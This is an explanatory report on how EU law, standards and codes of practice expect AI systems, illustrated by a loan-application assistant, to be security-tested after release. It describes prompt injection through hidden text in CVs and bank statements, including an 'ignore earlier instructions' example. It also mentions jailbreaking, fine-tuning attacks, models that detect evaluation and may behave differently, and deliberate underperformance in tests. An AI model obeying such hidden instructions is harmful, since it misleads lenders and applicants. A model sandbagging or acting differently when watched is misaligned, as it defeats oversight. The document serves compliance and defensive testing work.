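# Regulatory and standards expectations for ongoing security assessment of AI systems

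## What counts as ongoing security testing, and what makes an expectation binding?

Ongoing security assessment of an AI system means checking, after release, whether attackers can make the system fail, leak information or act on their behalf. Makers of ordinary software have done similar work for decades by scanning for known flaws, hiring people to attack their products and shipping fixes. The work is more complicated for AI because a product that runs on a language model can start behaving differently even if its maker's code hasn't changed. Legislators, standards bodies and regulators of banks and medical devices have responded with a growing number of texts on security after release, but few specify what to test, how often, or who should do it.

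Even specialists have not agreed on what the terms mean. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that participants could not answer, including "Does continuous really mean continuous?" and "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?"

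A software company might sell banks in the EU and the US a loan-application assistant built on another firm's language model. The assistant assesses individuals' creditworthiness from what applicants write and the documents they upload. The company releases an update every month.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, assigns duties by role. *Article 3*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online edition, which includes the 2026 amendments, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The assistant's maker is therefore the provider of the assistant, the firm that developed the language model is the provider of the model, and the banks are deployers. A bank that commissioned such an assistant and put it into service under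 the bank's own name would be both provider and deployer. The split matters for testing because no single company sees everything. The banks see the applications, the maker sees its own instructions and code, and only the model's provider knows for certain when the model has changed.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its developer's instructions and the material it has to work on as one run of text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing words in the material that the model follows as if the developer had written them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A loan applicant could similarly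 hide an instruction to rate them as low risk in white text on a white bank statement, where the model would read it but the loan officer would not see it.

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which are written so that the database never treats the contents of the field as a command. A language model, however, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks one passage as an instruction and another as data. David C concludes that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. Filters for suspicious phrases don't solve the problem, because an attacker can always reword the instruction.

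Developers can control how much damage a successful prompt injection does. If the assistant only drafts a summary for a loan officer, an injection misleads one officer about one application. If it can also search customer records and send emails, the attacker may be able to do both. David C advises developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools, and to use ordinary code to limit the actions the model can trigger.

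Testers can check whether the known fix for SQL injection is in place, but prompt injection has no final repair to verify. For prompt injection, they can measure how often particular attempts succeed and how far they get.

### Four activities behind one phrase

When a company says that it tests continuously, it may mean any of four things, and they find different faults.

Live monitoring means logging a system's inputs, outputs and calls to other software as people use it, and looking for anything odd. It can catch attacks that someone attempts. Attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right, and David C suggests looking for failed tool calls as a sign that someone is still practising. But monitoring can't reveal an attack that no one has tried yet, and it can miss one that worked cleanly. For example, an unjustified "low risk" rating looks much like a justified one unless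 someone compares it with the document. The logs also have to be detailed enough to show the hidden text. For a lender, that means storing applicants' financial papers, and participants in the NIST workshops worried about this conflict between detailed logging and privacy.

Regression testing means running old tests again after a change. Suppose the maker of the loan assistant keeps a file of doctored bank statements that once fooled the assistant. Running the file against each monthly release shows whether defences that used to work still do. This takes little effort, and the results can be compared from month to month. But the file contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of, so a release can pass every stored test and still fail against an attack with new wording.

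Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means devising new attacks on the system. Testers study how the current version works, try approaches that are not on any list, and adapt when an attempt fails. They might find that the assistant ignores hidden orders in bank statements but obeys them in the file name, or that two harmless-looking documents succeed as an attack when combined. Companies now sell automated versions as "continuous red teaming". Whether the attackers are people or software, a failure to break in shows only that the tested version withstood that amount of effort, skill and time. Rao and colleagues also cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

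In a process audit, the auditor reads records and interviews staff to find out who is responsible for security, whether the company ran the tests it promised, and what happened to the findings. The auditor may discover that nobody tested the March release, or that a known injection has gone unfixed for six months, but cannot tell whether an attack using a doctored bank statement would work today without having someone try it.

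Official language blurs these boundaries. Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any measurement after release, and their "security monitoring" includes measuring where a system is vulnerable to attack. Under their definition, a red-team exercise is monitoring. Other people use the word only for watching live traffic. A company that buys a logging tool to meet a duty to "monitor" may therefore have met all of the duty or only part of it, depending on which definition applies.

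### Why unchanged code needs new tests

In ordinary software, a tester who confirms a fix for SQL injection can reasonably expect it to hold until someone changes the code. That expectation is less reliable for an AI system, for four reasons.

Researchers and criminals keep finding new ways to attack AI assistants by rephrasing or hiding instructions, so a technique published in June can work against an assistant that passed every test in May. Ordinary software also faces new attacks, but they usually reveal a specific flaw that a programmer can remove.

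The underlying model can change too. The assistant's maker typically accesses the model by name over the internet, and the supplier can retrain it or adjust its safety filters without changing the name. Unless the contract or a fixed version number prevents this, the maker may learn of the change only from the assistant's behaviour. A model that has become better at following instructions might also follow hidden ones more readily, or it might resist them better, and the maker has to test to find out which. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to make sure they could monitor new features properly before using them.

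A third cause is a change in the systems connected to the model. If a bank connects the assistant to its customer database, or lets it fetch web pages to check an applicant's employer, the same injection can do more harm, and attackers gain new places to hide one. This can happen without any change to the assistant's core code. A test run before the database was connected doesn't measure the added danger.

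Finally, a language model can give different answers to identical inputs, so one passed test is weak evidence. Suppose a doctored bank statement fools the assistant once in twenty attempts on average. A tester who tries it once will miss the problem 95% of the time, and one who tries it twenty times will still miss it about 36% of the time, if the attempts are independent. In this case, renewed testing means making more attempts on the same version, and testing at a later date doesn't help by itself.

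### Dates, changes and events

Rules and contracts use three kinds of trigger for a new test: a date, a change to the system, or an event in the outside world.

A fixed test date is easy to write into a contract and to check. Yearly or quarterly tests also catch unannounced drift, such as a silent model update, though perhaps months late. But the schedule isn't tied to risk. If the loan assistant's maker tests in January and April, the February and March releases go out untested.

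A change trigger requires a test with each release, which for this assistant would mean at least twelve rounds a year. It works only if someone knows about the change, so an unannounced update to the underlying model would not prompt a test. It also needs a threshold, because few companies will repeat a full red-team exercise after a minor correction. For certain purposes, the AI Act uses "substantial modification" as its threshold. Article 3 defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements), and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Engineers may consider a much wider range of changes significant. For example, a new version of the language model may deserve a fresh attack test whether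 or not it meets the legal definition.

Event triggers prompt a test after news such as an incident at one of the banks, a newly published attack, or a warning from a security agency. They direct effort to where there is evidence of danger, but by design the testing starts only after the event. They also work only if someone follows the news and has the authority to order a test. Combining all three would be sensible, since each covers a gap that the others leave. However, Rao and colleagues found no agreement on how often to test, and they list among the open questions what should trigger a re-evaluation and when re-evaluation should stop.

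### From statute to contract

An expectation to test can reach a company from several directions, and its legal force depends on where it comes from.

| Source of the expectation | Whom it binds | What can follow if a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Everyone within the scope of the law | An authority can order corrections, impose fines or take the product off the market |
| Harmonised standard | Nobody directly | The company goes without the presumption of compliance and has to show compliance in another way |
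| Voluntary standard with certification | Only companies that choose it | The certifier refuses or withdraws the certificate, and customers may go elsewhere |
| Supervisory guidance | Often nobody in the strict sense, though supervised firms rarely disregard it | Examiners can criticise the firm and act under the statute behind the guidance |
| Contract | The parties | The other party can claim damages or leave |

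The order of the rows does not reliably show which expectations will affect a company first. Statutes tend to require a result, such as resistance to attacks, and leave the method open. One can reasonably infer from such a duty that somebody must test, but not how often or by what technique. A contract can specify both. A bank's contract could require the assistant's maker to arrange a new adversarial test every quarter and give notice of any change to the language model, even if no law mentioned either.

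Of the expectations that fall between statute and contract, harmonised standards are the hardest to classify, and a case from 2026 shows how they work. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then a later one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, October 2026 version). Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, give random variation in AI behaviour as one reason the subject is hard to standardise. The delay had legal consequences. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the high-risk rules, and its recitals list late standards as one cause of a heavier compliance burden than lawmakers had expected.

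The first standard adopted was EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as requirements and guidance for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. At that point the standard was voluntary, and following or ignoring it did not affect a company's position under the Act.

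According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, Commission staff review the substance of each finished standard against the Act, and the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, so a provider that follows it is now presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. In a reply published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission stated the general effect strongly, saying that the law automatically deems manufacturers compliant when they rely on cited standards.

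None of this required a change to the standard's text, and the standard remains voluntary. A provider can use its own method instead, but must demonstrate that the method satisfies the law. Article 40, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements that the standard covers. A standard on quality management does not establish that a particular assistant withstands a doctored bank statement, and in October 2026 the other standards that the Commission had requested for high-risk systems were still in development.

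Official encouragement without a citation does not have the same effect. The Commission presents its code of practice for general-purpose models as a compliance tool comparable to harmonised standards, but following the code gives no presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament briefing.

EN 18286 would become fully binding on the assistant's maker if a bank wrote it into their contract. The maker could not then answer a complaint from the bank by pointing out that the Act allows other ways to comply.

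## Does the EU AI Act require high-risk systems to be tested again after sale?

The AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk AI system before release and to monitor it afterwards, but no article explicitly requires them to attack the system again once customers are using it. A system is high-risk if the Act's main safety requirements cover its use or product type. Assessing individuals' creditworthiness is one of those uses, so these rules will apply to the loan assistant from 2 December 2027. Whether its maker will then have to keep testing depends on the combined effect of several articles.

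### Duties before release

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider to run risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks, estimate how serious they are under normal use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also use data from monitoring after release in this process and review the whole process regularly.

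Paragraph 8 requires providers to test "as appropriate" at any time "throughout the development process" and, in any event, before release. Read literally, this duty ends when the system is first released, while the duty to manage risk continues. But a provider that ships monthly updates is still developing the system, so the duty to test can reasonably cover later releases too. The words "as appropriate" still leave the provider some choice about which releases to test.

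Paragraph 8 also requires "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the provider must decide before the test what to measure and what result is good enough. For prompt injection, an obvious measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim. The provider might decide to release a version only if fewer than one in a hundred doctored bank statements change the rating. The Act doesn't specify a figure, but it does prevent the provider from choosing a threshold after seeing the results.

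*Article 15* requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that they reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. It covers robustness against errors and faults in one paragraph and deliberate attacks in another. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar technical distinction between natural shifts in the data and adversarial causes of wrong outputs. For example, if a recession changes what ordinary bank statements look like and the assistant starts to misjudge them, that is a natural shift, while white text hidden on a white page is an attack.

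The article lists flaws in the model itself and several attacks specific to AI: poisoning the training data, poisoning ready-made components used in training, feeding the model inputs designed to cause a mistake, and attacking the confidentiality of its data. It does not name prompt injection, but prompt injection fits the description of an input designed to cause a mistake. The article also covers, more generally, any attempt by unauthorised outsiders to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

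Where appropriate, the provider's measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" these attacks. This list covers more than prevention, which matters because nobody can prevent prompt injection completely. A provider that confines the assistant to drafting summaries, keeps it away from customer records and can withdraw a compromised release within an hour might satisfy Article 15 even if some injections succeed. The recital on cyberattacks in artificialintelligenceact.eu's edition supports this reading. It mentions security controls as a suitable measure and states that providers should take the underlying IT infrastructure into account, so the duty concerns the whole system and not only the model.

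Only *Article 17* addresses how often to test. It requires providers to keep a documented quality management system, which must include procedures for tests "before, during and after the development" of the AI system and the frequency of those tests. Requiring a frequency suggests that tests after development are repeated, though a provider could argue that they mean only the final check on a finished version.

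The provider chooses how often to test, within limits. It may scale its quality system to the size of its organisation, but it must still meet the rigour and level of protection that compliance requires. A start-up could therefore defend a modest testing programme more easily than one with no tests. If a provider's procedures specify quarterly tests, skipping one means that it isn't following its documented system. This gives a cautious provider a reason to commit to as little testing as possible. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, describes the 2025 draft of EN 18286, a standard for quality systems, as a set of controls that organisations can implement and audit.

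A bank or other financial institution that commissions its own assistant and becomes its provider can meet most of Article 17's quality-system duty, including the part on test frequency, by complying with the governance rules in EU financial law. It still has to meet the parts on risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting.

### Duties after release

*Article 72* requires post-market monitoring, the Act's term for the provider's planned collection and analysis of data on a system in use. The provider must collect this data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, and the data must allow it to evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with requirements that include Article 15. The maker therefore has to be able to tell whether the assistant is still accurate and adequately secure.

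The data may come from deployers or from "other sources". Article 72 does not list those sources or exclude the results of the provider's own attack tests. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. For example, if a bank's own AI agent reads the assistant's summaries, an instruction hidden in an applicant's document might reach the agent through a summary.

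The banks have a lighter duty. *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes, but does not require them to attack it. If the instructions call for loan officers to compare a sample of ratings with the original documents, the banks must have them do it. If the instructions do not mention manipulated documents, Article 26 gives the banks little guidance. A deployer with reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which helps investigators reconstruct an attack. Banks that comply with financial law's governance rules are treated as fulfilling the monitoring duty.

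Under *Article 73*, the provider must report a serious incident to the authorities no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that the limit is 10 days if the system may have caused a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The draft guidance, the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), repeats the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes deaths, serious injuries, disruption of infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

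An injection that makes the assistant disclose other applicants' financial records could be a serious incident, because data protection law protects a fundamental right. If the leak harmed applicants in several countries, the two-day limit might apply. An injection that gets one borrower a better rating probably wouldn't qualify, and neither would a weakness that a tester finds before anyone exploits it. Article 73 gives the maker a reason to investigate, and probably to repeat the attack, but only after serious harm.

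### When a change requires a new assessment

The Act comes closest to an express duty to test again after sale in its rules on substantial modification. Article 43 requires the provider to carry out a new conformity assessment after such a modification, even if the system stays with its current user. Recital 128 lists a new operating system or software architecture among the changes that may affect compliance, and treats the modified system as a new one. The full set of pre-release duties therefore applies again, including the testing that Article 9 requires before any high-risk system is released.

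The definition in Article 3 is narrower than the recital suggests because it excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in its first assessment. If the maker's original documentation says that it will move to newer versions of the language model and describes how it will check each one, a new version that follows this plan need not count as a substantial modification. The maker did not plan an unannounced update by the model's supplier, so that update may be a substantial modification if it weakens the assistant's resistance to attack. The maker can find that out only by testing. A newly published attack, however dangerous, does not trigger Article 43 because it does not change the product.

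The assistant's maker carries out the conformity assessment itself. The Act brings in a notified body (an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products) for biometric systems in some circumstances and for certain regulated products. *Annex VII* describes the procedure for the biometric systems. Before certification, a notified body that is not satisfied with the provider's tests must run adequate tests itself. The provider must tell the body about any later change that could affect compliance. After certification, the body must periodically audit the provider's quality system. During those audits it "may carry out additional tests" of the AI system, but it does not have to.

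### Why monitoring alone falls short

The argument for repeated attack tests rests on Articles 15 and 72 together. Article 15 requires the assistant to stay secure throughout its life, and Article 72 requires the provider to be able to evaluate whether it does. Data from ordinary use can support part of that evaluation. If the recession makes the assistant misjudge applicants, the banks will eventually see defaults on loans that it rated as safe. The same data is much weaker evidence of resistance to attack, because a month without incidents may only mean that nobody attacked.

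In an invented example, one in twenty doctored statements fools the current release, and three of the 100,000 applicants in a month submit one. If the attempts are independent, there is about an 86% chance that all three fail and the assistant does no harm. If one succeeds, it appears in the logs as one more "low risk" rating among thousands. A tester who submits 200 doctored statements to the same release can expect about ten successes, and so is likely to discover how weak the assistant is, which someone reading the logs would probably miss.

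Logs also contain no record of attacks that nobody has tried yet, so a provider cannot rely on them alone to evaluate whether the product still complies with Article 15 and needs someone to try such attacks.

Other provisions also suggest that high-risk systems need testing after sale. Article 9 requires regular review of known risks, and a new attack technique becomes a known risk once somebody publishes it. To judge whether the remaining risk is still acceptable, the maker needs some idea of how well the technique works on its own product. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from a German research institute, lists documented security tests, updated when necessary, among the ways to demonstrate compliance. The checklist is not binding, but it shows that people who don't sell testing subscriptions also infer a need for repeat testing.

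### The case against a duty to retest

A provider that wanted to avoid the expense of retesting could argue that the text of the Act does not require it. Article 9 requires testing before release. Article 15 covers how a system is "designed and developed". Article 72 concerns collecting data on a product's performance, which is different from staging attacks in a laboratory.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act expressly requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, and the Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, expressly requires regular security tests. The AI Act's articles on high-risk systems contain no such express requirement, which suggests that lawmakers left it out on purpose.

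The provider can also appeal to proportionality. Article 72 requires monitoring that is proportionate to the technology and its risks, Article 15 requires security solutions appropriate to the circumstances, and Article 17 takes the provider's size into account. A provider with fifteen employees might follow the research on new attacks, work out whether each one could reach its product, and rerun its stored attacks after every update, which costs far less than devising new attacks every month. It might also get more security for its money by removing the assistant's access to email than by measuring again how often someone can abuse that access.

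These objections show that the Act does not prescribe continuous red teaming, a particular testing interval or an outside tester. They are weaker against the claim that a provider needs current evidence that its system resists attack. The words "in any event" in Article 9 make testing before release a minimum, and Article 72 does not confine the provider to data from normal use. The contrast with Article 55 suggests that lawmakers did not want to impose a method on every high-risk system, but the provider must still achieve the result that Article 15 requires.

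Proportionality mostly affects how often and how deeply a provider tests, and it removes the need to test only for some systems. A credit-scoring program that has no language model and calculates from a fixed set of numbers in the bank's own records gives outsiders few ways to attack it. Close monitoring and a periodic design review could be enough while the program stays the same. The loan assistant changes every month and reads files from strangers who stand to gain money by deceiving it, so it is hard to see how its maker could evaluate "continuous compliance" without new attempts to break it.

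That is an inference from the text, and no court has confirmed it, because the high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and these could make the expectation explicit or narrow it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. As adopted in 2024, Part II of its Annex I requires manufacturers to carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of their products' security, an express duty that the AI Act's high-risk chapter lacks. The duty lasts for the product's support period, which is at least five years unless the product's expected period of use is shorter.

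The law does not define "regular" or name a method. A manufacturer could argue for a yearly exercise by hired attackers or a monthly automated scan, but not that a single test before release was enough.

Whether this duty applies to the loan assistant depends on how the maker delivers it. The law covers software that the banks install on their own machines. It generally does not cover a service that they use only through a browser, unless that service does remote processing that a covered product needs to perform one of its functions.

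Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, if a high-risk AI system and its manufacturer's processes meet that Act's essential requirements, the system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This applies only to the extent that the EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's compliance, covers those requirements. A recital in the Official Journal of the European Union summarises the rule this way, and the 2026 amendments added a matching provision to the AI Act as Article 42(3).

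A maker that takes this route has to test repeatedly, because the Cyber Resilience Act requires it. Scanning for ordinary software flaws is unlikely to be enough to support the maker's declaration, because Article 15 also covers inputs designed to make a model err. The route applies only to cybersecurity, so the maker still has to show that the assistant is accurate and robust, and still has to monitor it under Article 72.

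### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Until July 2026, the AI Act's main high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the loan assistant, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed that the duties begin only after it decided that standards and other compliance tools were available, six months later for stand-alone systems and 12 months later for AI in products. The European Parliament and the Council of member states chose fixed dates instead. The duties will therefore start even if the cybersecurity standard is unfinished, and providers would then have to find another way to show that they meet Article 15.

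The amendment postponed the duties without rewriting most of them. Articles 9 and 15 kept their wording. Article 17 changed only in its paragraph on proportionality, which now also mentions small mid-cap companies, the size class just above small and medium-sized ones. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) warned companies not to treat the extra time as a reason to delay, since the obligations remain and take considerable time to meet.

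Providers lost more from the change to Article 72. Under the original text, the Commission was to adopt a binding implementing act by 2 February 2026, with a template for the monitoring plan and a list of what the plan must contain. The Commission missed that date. Under the amended text, it is to issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start for stand-alone systems, and a recital describes the template as voluntary. The amendment's recitals justify the change as giving providers flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation. However, a voluntary template cannot settle whether a plan has to include attack tests, as a binding list could have.

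| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers start reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit where product safety law gives equivalent protection |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
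| 2 December 2027 | Main high-risk duties start for stand-alone systems |
| 11 December 2027 | Main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act start, including regular security tests |
| 2 August 2028 | Main high-risk duties start for AI in regulated products |

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the high-risk chapter, which contain Articles 9, 15, 17 and 26. Articles 43, 72 and 73 are elsewhere in the Act and kept the general start date of 2 August 2026. They have little practical effect yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until the later dates, and neither do the requirements against which providers must measure compliance under Article 72.

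Under a transitional rule, if the maker puts the assistant on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once its design undergoes "significant changes" after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but systems for private banks have no such deadline. An assistant launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years if its design stayed the same, even though attacks on it would keep improving. The monthly updates make that unlikely here, but the amendment doesn't explain how many small updates add up to a significant change, and a company that wants to remain exempt has a reason to keep each one small.

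The amended Article 25 also gives the language model's supplier firmer duties. The supplier and the assistant's maker must specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. The article doesn't mention notice of model updates, but the maker has a good argument for insisting that the agreement require it.

### Penalties

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* sets a fine for providers that breach their duties of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure, so a mid-cap maker with a turnover of €100 million could pay at most €3 million. The Digital Omnibus extended these fines to breaches of Article 25, so a model supplier that refuses to conclude the written agreement can also be fined. Under the Cyber Resilience Act as adopted, a manufacturer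 that doesn't meet the essential requirements, which include regular testing, can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover.

National authorities will supervise the loan assistant under the AI Act, because its maker and the developer of its language model are different companies. If one company had developed both, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, would generally supervise the assistant. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to give it access to an AI system and appoint outside experts. It can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate.

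None of these provisions makes a missed attack test an offence in itself under the AI Act. To fine the maker for poor security, an authority would have to argue that the assistant's protection was not "appropriate", or that the monitoring could not show whether it was, and the maker could dispute both. The authority would have an easier case if the maker's procedures required a test every quarter and its files contained no report for the spring.

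## What must providers of the most capable general-purpose models keep testing?

The maker of the loan assistant has to infer a duty to keep testing its product with simulated attacks, but the developer of the language model inside it may have an explicit one. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models on the EU market. According to the text in *Article 55* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, these providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

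A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm across the EU from a model's most advanced capabilities, for example if the model helps someone build a biological weapon. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The threshold may catch more models than lawmakers intended. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on these duties assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to comply, but in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

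Unlike the rules for high-risk systems, Article 55 specifically requires adversarial testing, but it doesn't set a timetable. *Recital 114* places the evaluations "in particular" before a model's first release and adds that providers should assess systemic risks continuously. A provider that keeps changing its model without repeating adversarial testing would have trouble explaining how it meets the expectation of continuous assessment, though it could argue from the recital that such testing belongs mainly before release.

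Article 55 is also narrower than the high-risk rules in one respect, because its tests are meant to find and reduce systemic risks. For example, it doesn't oblige the model's developer to test whether a doctored bank statement can win one borrower a better rating, because that is not a systemic risk.

### How often the Code of Practice calls for new tests

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies most of the missing timetable. It is voluntary, and its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models.

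A developer that signs the chapter first writes a framework setting out how much risk it will accept and how it will measure that risk. It then carries out a full risk assessment of each model by identifying the systemic risks, analysing them, and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. Every assessment must cover four risks: loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

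| Occasion | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies, such as a date, an amount of training, wider user access or new tools | Runs lighter evaluations, which it may automate |
| Before a model's first release | Completes a full risk assessment and reports to the AI Office |
| Before releasing a deliberate change that seriously undermines the reasons for considering the model safe | Completes a new full assessment and updates the report |
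| After another event with the same effect, such as a serious incident, a near miss or a much better testing method | Does the same within a reasonable time |
| Every six months, for its most capable models on the market | Sends the AI Office an updated report based on a full assessment |
| At least every 12 months after release | Reviews whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it |

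The code therefore uses all three kinds of testing trigger: dates, changes and events. The six-month rule is the nearest thing in EU AI law to a fixed testing interval, but it has exceptions. A developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one already assessed. When a full assessment is due, the developer needn't repeat the parts of the last one that are still appropriate, so two full assessments in a year could involve much less than two complete rounds of attacks.

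The lighter evaluations have no fixed frequency or minimum content. A developer could run an automated set of attacks every night or a short benchmark once a quarter, if it can justify the choice to the AI Office.

### What the tests must include

The chapter lists red teaming as one possible method of evaluation, alongside question sets, benchmarks and simulations. A developer could not rely on question sets alone, because its evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. To the extent that its case for releasing the model depends on safeguards, the evaluations must also measure how well those safeguards hold up "under adversarial pressure". The chapter's examples of such pressure are jailbreaking, in which someone words a request to get around the model's safety training, and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further to remove its refusals.

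The testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. They must also use techniques that reduce the chance of the model deliberately underperforming, and test it with tools like those it will have when deployed. The developer has to give them enough computing power and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which lets them find out what the model could do if someone got past its defences.

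The chapter describes at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. A developer that updates its model every month could not fit an evaluation that long between releases, which helps explain why the code reserves full assessments for changes that seriously affect the risk.

### Outside evaluators

The Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing, but the code generally requires both. In a full assessment, both the developer's own staff and outside evaluators must test the model. The outside evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned and must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management. A small testing firm that earns most of its income from one AI company might not count as independent.

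The code allows two exceptions. The first is for models at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. The second is for developers that searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. These developers must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning where it exists. This duty does not apply to models that are at least as safe as one already assessed. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These conditions protect evaluators who find something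 embarrassing, but the developer still chooses the evaluators, using criteria that it writes and publishes.

### Monitoring after release

The code's post-market monitoring covers both how people use a model and what new weaknesses it has. Developers must gather information about the model's abilities, behaviour and effects. If they also run products on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, they must monitor it inside those products. Suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, privacy-preserving logs, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Developers must consider these methods but don't have to adopt all of them.

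The deadline for reporting an incident runs from the moment the developer learns that its model was involved, even indirectly. The deadlines are largely those for high-risk systems, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for most other serious harm, but the code adds a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days that includes an analysis of the cause.

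If hidden text in a loan application made the assistant leak other applicants' records, the model's developer might have to report the leak, along with the assistant's maker. The developer would probably need the maker to tell it about the leak first, so the code requires developers to help companies that build on their models report incidents.

### Attacks on the developer's own systems

Safeguards offer little protection if thieves can copy a model and remove them. The code therefore requires developers to secure their networks, offices and stored models against at least an attacker comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A developer is exempt if its model is less capable than one that anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

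The code calls for "frequent red-teaming" of network and physical access to check these defences, but only "as appropriate", and it doesn't define "frequent". The developer needs regular reviews by independent security firms only if its own expertise is inadequate. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The code sets few firm intervals, but at least every six months the developer must check the permissions of people and software with access to unreleased models.

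The same document thus uses "red teaming" for both trying to break into a data centre, which tests the company's security, and trying to jailbreak the model, which tests the model itself. A report on one of these tests is not evidence about the other.

### Signatories and other providers

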